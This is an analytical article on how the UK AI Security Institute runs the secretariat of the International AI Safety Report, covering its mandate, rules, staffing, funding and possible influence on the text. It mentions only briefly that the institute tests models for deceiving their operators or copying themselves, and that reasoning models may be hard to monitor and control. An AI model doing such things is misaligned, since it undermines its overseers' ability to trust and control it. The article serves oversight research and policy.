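# The UK AI Security Institute as secretariat of the International AI Safety Report

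## How a UK institute came to run an international report

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries, and which technical methods reduce them. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of the Quebec AI institute Mila. He appoints the researchers who write the text, and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the drafts. The UK government commissioned the Report in November 2023 and provides its secretariat, the staff who organise the work, through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Some members of the secretariat work at Mila.

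The institute does its own research in the field the Report reviews. It tests AI models, publishes results and briefs British ministers. As a British government body, it also organises the Report, which is meant for many governments, and people disagree about how far this lets it shape the evidence.

### What the countries agreed at Bletchley Park

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments attended, along with academics, civil society groups and the heads of AI companies. On the first day, the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the opportunities and risks of AI and the need for joint action on "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models. On the second day, according to the UK government (2023), which chaired the summit, the governments agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report led by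 Bengio.

The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), a short statement, sets out the terms. The planned report would review the latest research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models and come out before the next summit. A group of leading academics would support Bengio, and an Expert Advisory Panel with members from the summit countries and other partner countries would advise him. The UK, "as the host of this AI Safety Summit", would set up the secretariat. The statement lists 29 states, including China and the United States, and the European Union as represented.

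The text describes a single report. It contains no budget, no term for the secretariat and no procedure for moving it elsewhere. Britain got the job because it was hosting that summit. When the first full edition appeared in January 2025, the UK government announced that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home for it.

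British accounts of who decided what at Bletchley differ slightly. In its summary of the summit, the UK government said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had commissioned Bengio. In its closing press release, it said the countries had agreed that he would lead the work, while ministers told the UK Parliament that all the countries present had "welcomed the UK's initiative". These accounts are consistent if the UK proposed the report and its chair and the other countries agreed. By January 2025, in *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government was describing this agreement as a mandate from "more than 30 countries". That fairly describes the support for having a report, but it would be an overstatement to say that 30 governments designed it or chose who would run it.

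Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed a global expert panel a week before the summit. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he justified the commission by arguing that governments had lacked any shared understanding of the risks until that week and now needed one that kept pace with the technology. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He said every country had committed to nominate experts.

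There is less public information about why the government chose Bengio. It cited his Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Neither the summit statement nor Sunak's speech explains how ministers settled on him or whether they considered anyone else. They may have wanted a famous academic who worked outside Britain and already advised the UN because the report had to look independent of its host, but this is a guess.

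### From "State of the Science" to the International AI Safety Report

The Report has had three names. The UK government launched it as the "State of the Science" report, according to the government's press release on the interim edition, titled *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. The interim edition, published in May 2024, was called the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition, in January 2025, took the present name, the *International AI Safety Report*.

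| Date | Publication | Summit that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| 29 January 2025 | First full report | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | None directly; issued between full editions |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | None directly; issued between full editions |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 |

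The full editions are timed to the summits, and the second is the latest. The Key Updates are short reports on developments too urgent to leave for a year. The first Key Update covers advances in "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and new evidence on how hard such models may be to monitor and control.

The report's subject changed along with its title. At Bletchley the countries had asked for a report on frontier AI, but the interim report covered only general-purpose AI. The UK government's publication page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines this as "AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks". The definition includes a chatbot that drafts letters, writes software and answers chemistry questions, but not a program that only reads chest X-rays. The category is wider than frontier AI because a model can be general without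 being among the most advanced. The first full edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to mitigate them.

The Report synthesizes existing studies and includes no experiments of its own. It assesses how much each study shows and describes where researchers agree, where they disagree and where the answer is unknown. The interim report, for instance, set out several views on whether future progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, without choosing between them. It also presented the risk of humanity losing control over AI as a matter on which experts disagree.

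The Report also makes no policy recommendations, a limit that dates from the Bletchley statement. The first full edition, for example, describes an "evidence dilemma" but leaves governments to decide how to respond. A government that acts before the evidence on a risk is clear may impose useless measures, and one that waits may be unprepared when the harm arrives.

The report proposes no laws and covers only existing research, so influence over it is limited to the selection of studies, the weight each one gets, the risks that receive a chapter and the wording of the findings. Those choices can still matter a great deal to a minister who reads only the summary.

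The Report's first two editions also looked like British government publications. Both appeared on the government's website, the first full report has a DSIT publication number, and enquiries about the interim report went to a DSIT email address. The government has since moved the series to a dedicated website, where all updates and future editions are to appear.

### The institute that took on the secretariat

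The Report and the institute came out of the same summit. In his closing speech, Sunak complained that the only people testing new AI models were the companies that built them, and announced that the British and American governments would each set up a safety institute to test them too. The British one grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had created earlier in 2023.

Ministers set out the plan that month in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It would not be a regulator or certify any system as safe, and developers would still decide whether to release their systems.

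The AI Security Institute's core work is evaluating AI models. Staff obtain access to a model, often before its release, and measure how far it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, how easily users can break its safeguards, and whether it shows abilities such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. A recent example on the institute's home page compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Findings like this are useful evidence for a synthesis of research on AI risk.

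The government announced in the founding paper that the institute would house the secretariat, and in the same sentence said it expected the institute's "cutting-edge research" to inform the Report. Ministers evidently saw the two roles as complementary. They did not discuss in that passage whether the roles might conflict.

The institute has since become large for a body of its kind. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute said it had £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. The American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute also lists Bengio, the Report's Chair, as a member of its advisory board, so he advises the organisation that hosts his secretariat. The institute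 makes this tie public, but it is easy to miss when the Report is described as independent.

### The new name

On 14 February 2025, about two weeks after the first full report came out, science secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and closer links with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

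The announcement also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that his department was handling those matters elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He had also instructed the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

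Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it had focused on security from the start. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) went further and called the security risks the priorities on which the team had "always focussed".

The founding paper does not entirely support that. In it, the government put both safety and security in scope and listed "societal impacts" as one of four areas for early evaluations, with biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the examples. It also suggested research on detecting bias in training data. The institute may have done little to carry out these plans before 2025, in which case its daily work changed less than its published remit. But the published remit did narrow. The research areas that the institute gave as examples in mid-2026 include cyber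 misuse, the control of AI systems and societal resilience, but not bias.

The change left the more speculative dangers in scope. In both the letter and the written statement, Kyle cited the 2025 Report, "led by Yoshua Bengio", for its warning that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He did not mention the secretariat in either. The exclusion of bias is what matters for the Report, because the interim edition had listed biased decisions among the harms of general-purpose AI, and the staff organising the next Report would now be working inside an institute that had set the subject aside.

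### Where the institute sits now

The institute belonged to DSIT until the summer of 2026. In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised the government and distributed DSIT's functions among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* reported the same transfer, and in November 2026 the government's page for the institute described it as part of the Cabinet Office.

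The official documents assign the institute to the Cabinet Office, but some sources place it elsewhere. The institute's website still listed it under DSIT at the start of December 2026, which was out of date. Some accounts put it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that Burnham created in the same reorganisation to house Number 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve him. This mistake is understandable because that office contains a new AI Taskforce.

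The move brought the institute closer to the centre of power, and its dealings with Number 10 have become very public. On 30 November 2026 its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a briefing on the growing risks of AI that Burnham had asked them to release. The same day, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK government, 2026), Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, offered other countries the institute's expertise, and announced that the institute would publish proposals for new international standards. The institute, which was only just being set up when the countries at Bletchley accepted a secretariat from it in 2023, now helps to prepare the British government's position in negotiations with some of those countries.

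## What the secretariat does and who has the last word

At Bletchley the countries agreed to have a report, a chair, a panel and a secretariat, but they did not settle who would do what. Three months later, on 1 February 2024, the UK government set out the division of labour in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of 33 short paragraphs known as the principles and procedures. The government announced the panel the same day and said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the principles. It later said that the Chair and the panel had agreed the principles and procedures, but it did not say who drafted them.

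Under the document's quality standards, reports should cite only high-quality sources, though some of these will not be peer-reviewed because the field moves so fast. Reports should state where experts agree, explain why others disagree, disclose contributors' interests and stay neutral on policy. The process should be open, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". That exception is odd for a review of existing research, and the document contains no explanation of when it would apply. The remaining paragraphs assign powers, mostly to the Chair and the secretariat.

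### The Chair's powers

Bengio has "final decision-making authority" over the scope of the Report, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the final wording. He appoints the writers and a separate group of senior advisers, which in 2026 included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. He also chairs the panel's meetings, but the panel only advises him, and neither it nor the secretariat can veto any of the text.

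The power over scope has affected what the report covers. For the interim report, Bengio took comments on scope from the panel and then limited the text to general-purpose AI. In a note at the end of that edition, which the UK government published, he wrote that he was confident this was the right decision. In the 2026 edition, he announced a further narrowing to emerging risks, "following extensive consultation".

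Bengio's control over content is easiest to see in the first full edition. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and shortly afterwards OpenAI shared test results for o3, a model that did clearly better than earlier ones on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. In a two-page Chair's note in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) warned that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

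The published editions describe his authority more loosely than the rules do. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the whole writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. According to the disclaimer, the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the Report even though it does not necessarily represent his views. The rules formally allow Bengio to overrule the writers, which is compatible with these descriptions if he usually leaves the drafting to them and steps in only when he has to.

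The rules don't cover how the Chair is chosen, renewed or replaced. In practice British ministers have done it. According to DSIT's procurement notice *International Resource* (April 2025), Bengio held the post as a "direct Ministerial Appointment", and the secretary of state had agreed to extend it by twelve months for the second edition. In his forewords to the interim and first full reports, Bengio wrote that the government's agreement to give the scientists "complete independence" was important to him. A minister could presumably let Bengio's appointment lapse, but the rules give ministers no say over what he publishes.

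### The secretariat's duties

Under the rules, the secretariat "oversees all administrative tasks related to the Report" and makes sure it is published on time and to a high standard. Several of its duties go beyond administration.

The secretariat handles the paperwork of recruiting the writing group and "should advise the Chair on the composition of this group", but Bengio, as Chair, makes the appointments. Much of the paperwork has since gone to Mila. In the 2025 notice, DSIT explained that the institute needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the writers, along with designers, proofreaders and a copyeditor. DSIT considered it essential that these people be directly accountable to the Chair, and argued that only a contract with Mila could achieve this. The arrangement separates the writers somewhat from the British civil service, although the British government still pays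 for them.

The secretariat also leads the formation of the Expert Advisory Panel, "by working closely with the appropriate nations". It cannot choose the members, because each government nominates its own, so it mostly collects nominations and keeps the list up to date. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025 still listed the seats of Australia and the Philippines as "awaiting nomination". Australia later filled its seat with Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

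The July 2025 list has 33 seats, for 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. Some members are academics, but the American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce and the Japanese nominee was an executive at Sony. Britain's seat belonged to the chief scientific adviser of DSIT, the department that contained the institute at the time, so the secretariat handled comments from a panel that included an official from its own department. According to the list, members are also to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, a job that is not in the 2024 rules.

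Once a draft exists, the secretariat convenes the panel, which should meet at least twice for each report. The secretariat then collates the members' comments and coordinates the edits. The rules do not specify how this is done, but with more than 30 nominees, somebody has to group similar comments, spot the ones that contradict each other, send them to the right writers and track what happened to each.

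The secretariat's broadest duty is to meet the Chair regularly and "advise the Chair in all their duties". Those duties include the report's scope and wording, so the secretariat may advise on both. It should also advise him on making the text suitable for a policy audience, which affects what goes into the summary and how plainly it is written. The rules don't limit this advice or require it to be published, so people can disagree about how much influence it gives the secretariat.

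Official descriptions of the job are usually more modest. According to the press release for the 2026 edition, the secretariat sits in the institute "to provide operational support" (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The UK government describes the interim report on the institute's website as "coordinated by AISI". Ministers said more bluntly in a written answer to Parliament that the UK itself "is secretariat" to the Report (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). "Operational support" fairly describes most of the tasks in the rules, but it leaves out the advice.

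The rules also made the secretariat responsible for exploring how to deliver reports after 2024, with the aim of announcing a plan before the first full edition appeared. The UK government announced the plan in the press release for that edition, saying that it would keep the secretariat for the time being and that Bengio would remain Chair for 2025.

### The 2026 edition from planning to publication

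The second full edition took about a year. Daniel Privitera, the previous edition's lead writer, and Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, advised Bengio during a planning phase from February to July 2025. In April the government announced that it intended to hire Mila again, and the new contract was due to start on 3 June. Privitera and Mindermann stayed on as consultants from July.

Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria led the writing. Three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other contributors worked under them. Many of the same people produced the two Key Updates that autumn. The second, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), credits the panel and the secretariat much as a full edition does, although the 2024 rules do not provide for such updates.

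The review had two stages. Outside specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. The team then combined the drafts into one and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 30 civil society organisations.

Companies had no part in the interim report. Bengio wrote in his closing note that he had excluded them to avoid conflicts of interest, and that the short schedule had allowed him to include only a few civil society groups. He then asked companies and civil society groups to email the secretariat evidence for the first full edition. That edition credits reviewers from 14 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu but not OpenAI.

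AI companies have a conflict of interest when they comment on a report about the dangers of their products, but they also know things about their models that nobody else does. At least two of the civil society groups that reviewed the 2026 edition were not outsiders either, since SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI each had a staff member among its writers.

After the review, the writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair considered the comments and adopted them "where appropriate". The 2026 edition does not mention the secretariat in its account of this stage, but the UK government wrote that the secretariat had organised the review of the previous edition. The 2026 edition has no annex of comments and replies, so readers cannot tell which suggestions the team turned down or why.

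The Report came out on 3 February 2026. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced it from Montreal in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The British government had issued its own press release for the previous year's launch.

### What happens when a panel member objects

The following example is invented. Suppose a draft of the Report contains the sentence "AI chatbots help amateurs make biological weapons". A panel member from country A reads the studies behind it and finds that they only show chatbots doing well on biology exams. She wants the sentence to read "may help". Under the 2024 rules, and with the review process of the 2026 edition, her objection would go through these steps:

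1. The secretariat receives her comment, puts it together with those of the other members and passes them to the writers.
2. The writers look at the studies again. If they agree with her, they change the sentence, the secretariat coordinates the edit, and the matter ends there.
3. Suppose instead that the member from country B likes the original wording and says so. The secretariat convenes the panel, and Bengio chairs the discussion. He and the secretariat share the task of working towards a consensus among the members, perhaps with a compromise such as "give amateurs some of the information they would need".
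4. If the members still disagree, Bengio decides alone. Say he keeps the original sentence.
5. The panel then receives a near-final version of the whole Report. The member from country A can have her view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but the sentence stays as it is.

The secretariat has no vote, but it handles the objection at every step except the fourth. The panel member cannot block the sentence or force a vote. This differs greatly from the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The Report is therefore quicker to produce and harder for a single government to water down, but a government's nominee on the panel has not necessarily accepted every line. Under the rules, only panel members can record a dissent, and writers, senior advisers and companies have no equivalent right.

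At least one edition has printed a formal dissent. The "Differing views" section of the interim report has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee. The other 31 members recorded nothing there. In one entry, Seoighe complained that the report's tone was "excessively negative" and could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. In the other, he asked future editions to assess generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the flow of information, and to include human rights assessments, whose absence he considered a significant omission. Both entries concern the report's tone and coverage, so they do not show how the procedure would handle a dispute over a particular finding, like the one in the example.

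Neither the January 2025 edition nor the February 2026 edition lists a section of differing views in its table of contents. A dissent could still appear in a footnote, which the rules also allow. If there are no dissents, that may be because the writers had more time to deal with complaints in the text than they had for the interim report, which Bengio described as the product of "extremely rapid collaboration". Members may also have felt less need to distance themselves, since the 2026 edition states that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that it does not endorse any policy.

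The report has no dissent section, but in the January 2025 edition the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major".

### Who works in the secretariat

The contributor lists are the best public evidence of how big the secretariat is.

| Edition | Names from the institute | Names from Mila | Copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | None given; "UK Government Secretariat" | 1 | Crown copyright |
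| First full report, January 2025 | 8 | 2 | Crown owned |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | 8 | 5 | Crown owned |
| Second full report, February 2026 | 9 | 5 | Crown owned |

Mila's share has grown from two of ten names to five of fourteen, but the institute still supplies most of the staff. The institute's staff also change more often. Only three of its eight names from January 2025 appear again in February 2026, while both of Mila's do. Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila has appeared on all four lists.

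These counts don't distinguish someone who helped for a month from someone who worked full time all year. The lists also omit job titles. One title is public because a member of the secretariat took part in a conference in Singapore, and the Singapore Conference on AI's *Freya Hempleman* (2025) gives hers as "International Lead". That suggests the secretariat had someone in charge of relations with other governments, which would make sense because it has to collect nominations from 30 of them.

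The lists do not show whether any of the nine institute staff also work on the institute's own research or on its advice to ministers. Bengio appears happy with the staff. After the interim report, he called the secretariat "incredibly well organized, agile and thoughtful" on his website.

### Money, copyright and the website

The British government has published two awards to Mila for the Report. The earlier one, for £200,000, covers both the interim and the first full report, although the parties only concluded the contract on 16 August 2024, three months after the interim report came out. It appears in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a notice from DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, the purchasing office that DSIT shared with the energy department. In May 2025 DSIT awarded Mila £720,000 for the second edition, with a contract running until 31 March 2026.

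The government awarded both contracts to Mila without competition. In 2024 it said only that, for "technical reasons", no other supplier could provide the services. In 2025 it argued that Mila had the necessary expertise, with the largest concentration of academic deep learning researchers, and that the writers had to answer to Bengio. The second argument follows from the choice of Chair, because once ministers had appointed Bengio and decided that his own organisation should employ the writers, no other supplier could have qualified. The 2025 notice records that officials carried out a conflicts assessment but does not include the findings.

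The two awards total £920,000. The larger equals about 1 per cent of the institute's yearly funding, so the Report is a small expense for the institute. The full cost is higher, because neither award covers the institute's own staff in the secretariat. Their salaries presumably come out of its general budget, and no figure for them seems to have been published.

The British state also owns the text. The 2024 rules made the first two publications "UK Crown Copyright and Crown owned copyright", and the later editions carry the notice "Crown owned". Work by British officials is normally Crown copyright, while "Crown owned" usually refers to work by outsiders who have transferred their rights to the state. The change of label after the interim report therefore fits a text by independent researchers. The government still has little control over how others use the Report, because it publishes every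 edition under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, translate or adapt the text if they credit the source.

Every edition from the interim report to the 2026 edition lists the same DSIT mailbox for enquiries. Readers with questions about the content of the January 2025 edition were also supposed to write to the scientific lead, Mindermann, then at Mila.

The Report moved from gov.uk to its own website. On 22 October 2025 the UK government added a link to the new site on the interim report's gov.uk page, and it has also withdrawn the gov.uk page for the 2025 edition. Both gov.uk pages offered the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. On the new site, the Report no longer appears among British policy papers, but the copyright, the mailbox and most of the secretariat stayed British.

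### The promised revision of the rules

The organisational rules and the dispute procedure applied, by their own terms, only to the interim report and the first full edition. They were supposed to be reviewed and updated before any further reports came out, but the document does not specify by whom.

There is no sign that this happened in time for the Key Updates. The UK government's page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), has a change log, which in October 2025 showed only one change since publication, a new list of panel members dated 4 July 2025. The same page mentioned the second edition and presented the 2024 document as the procedure for the Report, so officials evidently considered it still in force.

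By then parts of it were out of date. Its timetable ended in 2024, and its description of the panel left out the OECD, which had joined for the first full edition. The rules also made the secretariat responsible for convening the panel, whereas DSIT's April 2025 notice listed this among the Chair's tasks.

The Chair and the panel may have agreed new rules after October 2025, or agreed them without publishing them. The 2026 edition's account of its process mentions neither the old rules nor new ones. The process it describes is close to the 2024 procedure, so the team probably kept using that. If so, a panel member who wanted to record a dissent in the 2026 edition was relying on a right that, on a strict reading, had expired a year earlier.

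## Two accounts of the secretariat's influence on the report

The rules give Bengio the final say and the secretariat most of the work that leads up to it, so people who agree about the rules can still disagree about who shapes the Report. On what can be called the independence account, the secretariat arranges meetings and circulates documents while the scientists decide what goes into the text. On the process account, whoever does this work affects the result without writing any of the text.

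The British government holds the independence account, and Bengio's public statements support it. Nobody seems to have published a full version of the process account for this Report, but political scientists have made the same case about other secretariats, and much of it applies here.

### The case that the scientists decide

The UK government has made the boldest claim, writing on its publication page for the 2025 edition that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The scientists have made narrower claims. Bengio wrote of "complete independence" in his foreword, and in 2026 he and colleagues again claimed "full discretion" for the writers.

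The government's sentence is wrong if taken literally. Government officials and companies commented on the drafts, and the government wrote on the same page that the writers had used the feedback where needed. Anyone whose comment the writers adopted had some influence. The sentence is defensible if "influence" means the power to insist on a change, since full discretion means that the writers could refuse any change, however much advice they took.

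The contributor lists support this account. The institute employed none of the 2025 edition's writers, who were a scientific lead, a lead writer and a writing group of 28. It also employed none of the 33 lead writers, chapter leads, core writers and writing group members of the 2026 edition, and nobody in the secretariat is listed as a writer in either year. The writers with the closest links to the British state are Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, who wrote for both editions, and Nicole Wheeler, who by 2026 had moved from the University of Birmingham to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder. Neither organisation is part of the AI Security Institute. The lists give only the writers' affiliations at the time, so some writers may have worked at the institute earlier or later.

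The choice of writers and advisers also supports the independence account. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton was a writer for both editions, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser for both. They wrote *AI Snake Oil* and have argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually and that society can handle with fairly ordinary policies. Bengio appointed them even though he worries about catastrophe far more than they do. An institute that wanted to use the Report to exaggerate the dangers would have had good reason to advise him against appointing them.

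Although one sceptic among 28 writers can be outvoted or ignored, and a senior adviser can only advise, Kapoor and Narayanan both returned for the second edition. They are unlikely to have done so if they thought a British government office had rigged the first.

The institute also has an incentive to limit its own influence on the Report. The Report is useful to Britain because other governments take it seriously, including China, whose nominee in 2025 was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Those governments would have little reason to take it seriously if they found the secretariat adding British views to the text. Since 96 experts contributed to the 2025 edition, many people could have noticed and complained.

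Ministers have written forewords to the Report under their own names. Peter Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, signed a joint foreword in 2025. In 2026, Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government, and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, each wrote one. Narayan promised continued British support for institutions "including the AI Security Institute". This promotes the Institute, but readers can see that the promotion comes from a minister.

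### How a secretariat can have influence without writing

The standard work on the process side is *Managers of Global Change*, a 2009 book edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner about the staff of international environmental organisations. Its framework chapter, *Studying the influence of international bureaucracies*, distinguishes cognitive, normative and executive influence.

*Introduction* (Jörgens, Kolleck and Well, 2024), the opening chapter of a book on the same subject, reviews the findings of later researchers who have built on this. Secretariats have few formal powers, and their influence comes mostly from expertise, knowing the procedures, and being the one office everybody deals with. The secretariat of the UN desertification convention, for example, was central to setting up a permanent committee that most donor countries did not want.

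The secretariat of the biodiversity convention drafted decisions for governments to adopt. Governments usually amended or rewrote the drafts on contested subjects, but they often adopted the technical ones with small changes. If the same is true of the Report, the secretariat probably has little effect on the passages about losing control of AI, because the experts argue over those. It would have more effect on things that few people contest, such as the order of points in a summary.

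The theory does not fit this secretariat perfectly, because Biermann and Siebenhüner defined an international bureaucracy as a body outside the direct control of any single national government, and the institute is part of the British government. Much of the research is about whether staff can escape the control of the governments they serve, whereas the worry here is that most of the staff are too close to one government. Jörgens and colleagues cite an older argument that secretariats have less freedom to act when one or a few states hold most of the relevant capabilities. That would suggest that any influence here belongs to Britain more than to the individual staff.

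**Cognitive influence** means changing what people know or believe. A secretariat has it when it acts as a "knowledge broker", choosing and summarising the information that others use. Here, the relevant power is collating the panel's comments. If twelve members ask for more about jobs and one asks for more about cyberattacks, a summary saying "members asked for more about jobs and cyberattacks" would be true but would mislead the writers about what the panel wants. This is only a possibility. Neither the comments nor the secretariat's summaries are public, so outsiders can't compare them.

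**Normative influence** means shaping the rules and agreements that countries make with each other, usually by helping them negotiate. The secretariat's closest equivalent is its power to work with Bengio towards a consensus when panel members disagree. The person who proposes a compromise often gets close to what they wanted, because the others are relieved to have something to accept. But the panel's consensus is not binding, since Bengio can write something else, so the secretariat has less to gain from proposing a compromise than it would in a treaty negotiation. No instance of such influence is documented, and the published editions do not record how the panel settled particular disagreements.

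**Executive influence** comes from helping countries carry out what they have agreed, for instance by training officials. It applies only loosely here, because governments are asked only to nominate someone and read the Report. The secretariat's nearest power is leading the formation of the panel. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), the AI Security Institute credited the UK with "coordinating 30 countries" for the interim report. A government with few AI specialists might ask the secretariat what sort of person to nominate, and the answer would affect which comments the writers receive. There is no public evidence that the secretariat ever suggested a nominee, and each government made its own decision.

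So the secretariat has the powers to exert each kind of influence, but nobody has shown that it used them to change the text.

### The comparison with the IPCC

The IPCC is a closer comparison than an environmental treaty, because it also produces reviews of research. Its permanent secretariat in Geneva handles plenary meetings, money and relations with governments. Each of its three working groups also has a technical support unit, which handles the selection of authors, runs the timetable and the review, and edits the chapters of the group's report into a consistent whole. The government of a rich country that provides one of the group's two chairs pays for the unit, which is usually based at that chair's institution. Britain has hosted a unit in five of the six assessment rounds.

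The political scientist Hannah Hughes interviewed people at every level of the IPCC for *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*. In 2010 she spoke to a member of the unit that had supported one working group on the third assessment. The staff member had scheduled the work, facilitated meetings and supported the chair. She was also an author of the technical summary and, in her words, was "making sure the science is ok". Hughes argues that such units are powerful because the IPCC cannot finish a report without them. The authors have other jobs and see mainly their own chapters, while the unit's staff work on the assessment full time and see all of it.

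Hosting a unit also seems to help the host government. At an IPCC plenary in South Korea in October 2010, Hughes counted 433 interventions from the floor. Three countries that were each hosting a support unit for the assessment then under way made more than a quarter of them: the United States made 50, Switzerland 43 and Germany 24. This does not prove that hosting led them to speak more, because governments that care a lot about climate research are also more likely to pay for a unit. Saudi Arabia intervened 33 times without hosting one. Still, a government that hears regularly how a report is going can prepare better for meetings about it.

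The same could happen with the AI Report. Britain's panel member in 2025 came from the institute's department and could presumably find out how a draft was progressing more easily than Chile's member could, though it is not known whether he did.

The institute's secretariat both deals with governments and supports the people producing the text, two jobs that the IPCC keeps apart. IPCC governments have defended the separation. After the fourth assessment, the head of the IPCC's Geneva secretariat asked for two science officers, and a task group of the panel refused because it wanted her office to concentrate on administration. The AI Report's rules don't restrict the secretariat to administration, and they allow it to advise Bengio on all of his duties.

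But the comparison also helps the independence account. The woman Hughes interviewed was an author, and no member of the AI secretariat has been one. The head of an IPCC support unit is typically an established scientist who manages the whole assessment. The nearest equivalents in 2025 were the edition's two leads, Mindermann at Mila and Privitera at the KIRA Center, a think tank. Neither worked for the institute. If the people who manage the writing have the most influence, as the process account holds, readers have at least as much reason to examine Mila, Bengio's organisation in Montreal, as the British institute.

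### The institute's researchers and the text

The institute's scientists have had some contact with the drafts. In the 2025 edition, the secretariat thanks seven people and organisations for their "support, comments and feedback". One is Geoffrey Irving, whom the institute listed as a research director in May 2024. Another is Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been AI adviser to the secretary of state and was DSIT's only AI researcher in June 2023. Most of the others came from outside government, such as the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

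This is the best evidence for the process account, but it is modest. The secretariat thanked a senior scientist at the host organisation for helping with the Report, which suggests that his help went through its staff instead of the formal review. The acknowledgement covers support as well as comments, so he may not have commented on the text. If he did, nobody has published what he wrote or whether the writers used it.

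There is also an innocent explanation, which is that Irving was an obvious person to ask. He is an expert on the safety of AI models, his colleagues were testing the most advanced ones, and the secretariat worked in the same organisation. But he was a government employee, and the government said there had been no government influence. The acknowledgement also leaves out his employer, so only readers who knew who he was would see the connection.

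In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues thank about 70 "informal reviewers", again without giving their affiliations. At least one, Kobi Hackenburg, has done research at the institute on how well AI can persuade people. He presumably read the section on influence and manipulation, although the list does not show who reviewed which sections. The list also includes Allan Dafoe and James Manyika, who both work for Google.

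Under the UK government's 2024 rules, reports should disclose contributors' interests, but a list of 70 names alone discloses little about those interests. A specialist will recognise many of the names, but the Report is also meant for civil servants in countries with small AI fields, who probably won't.

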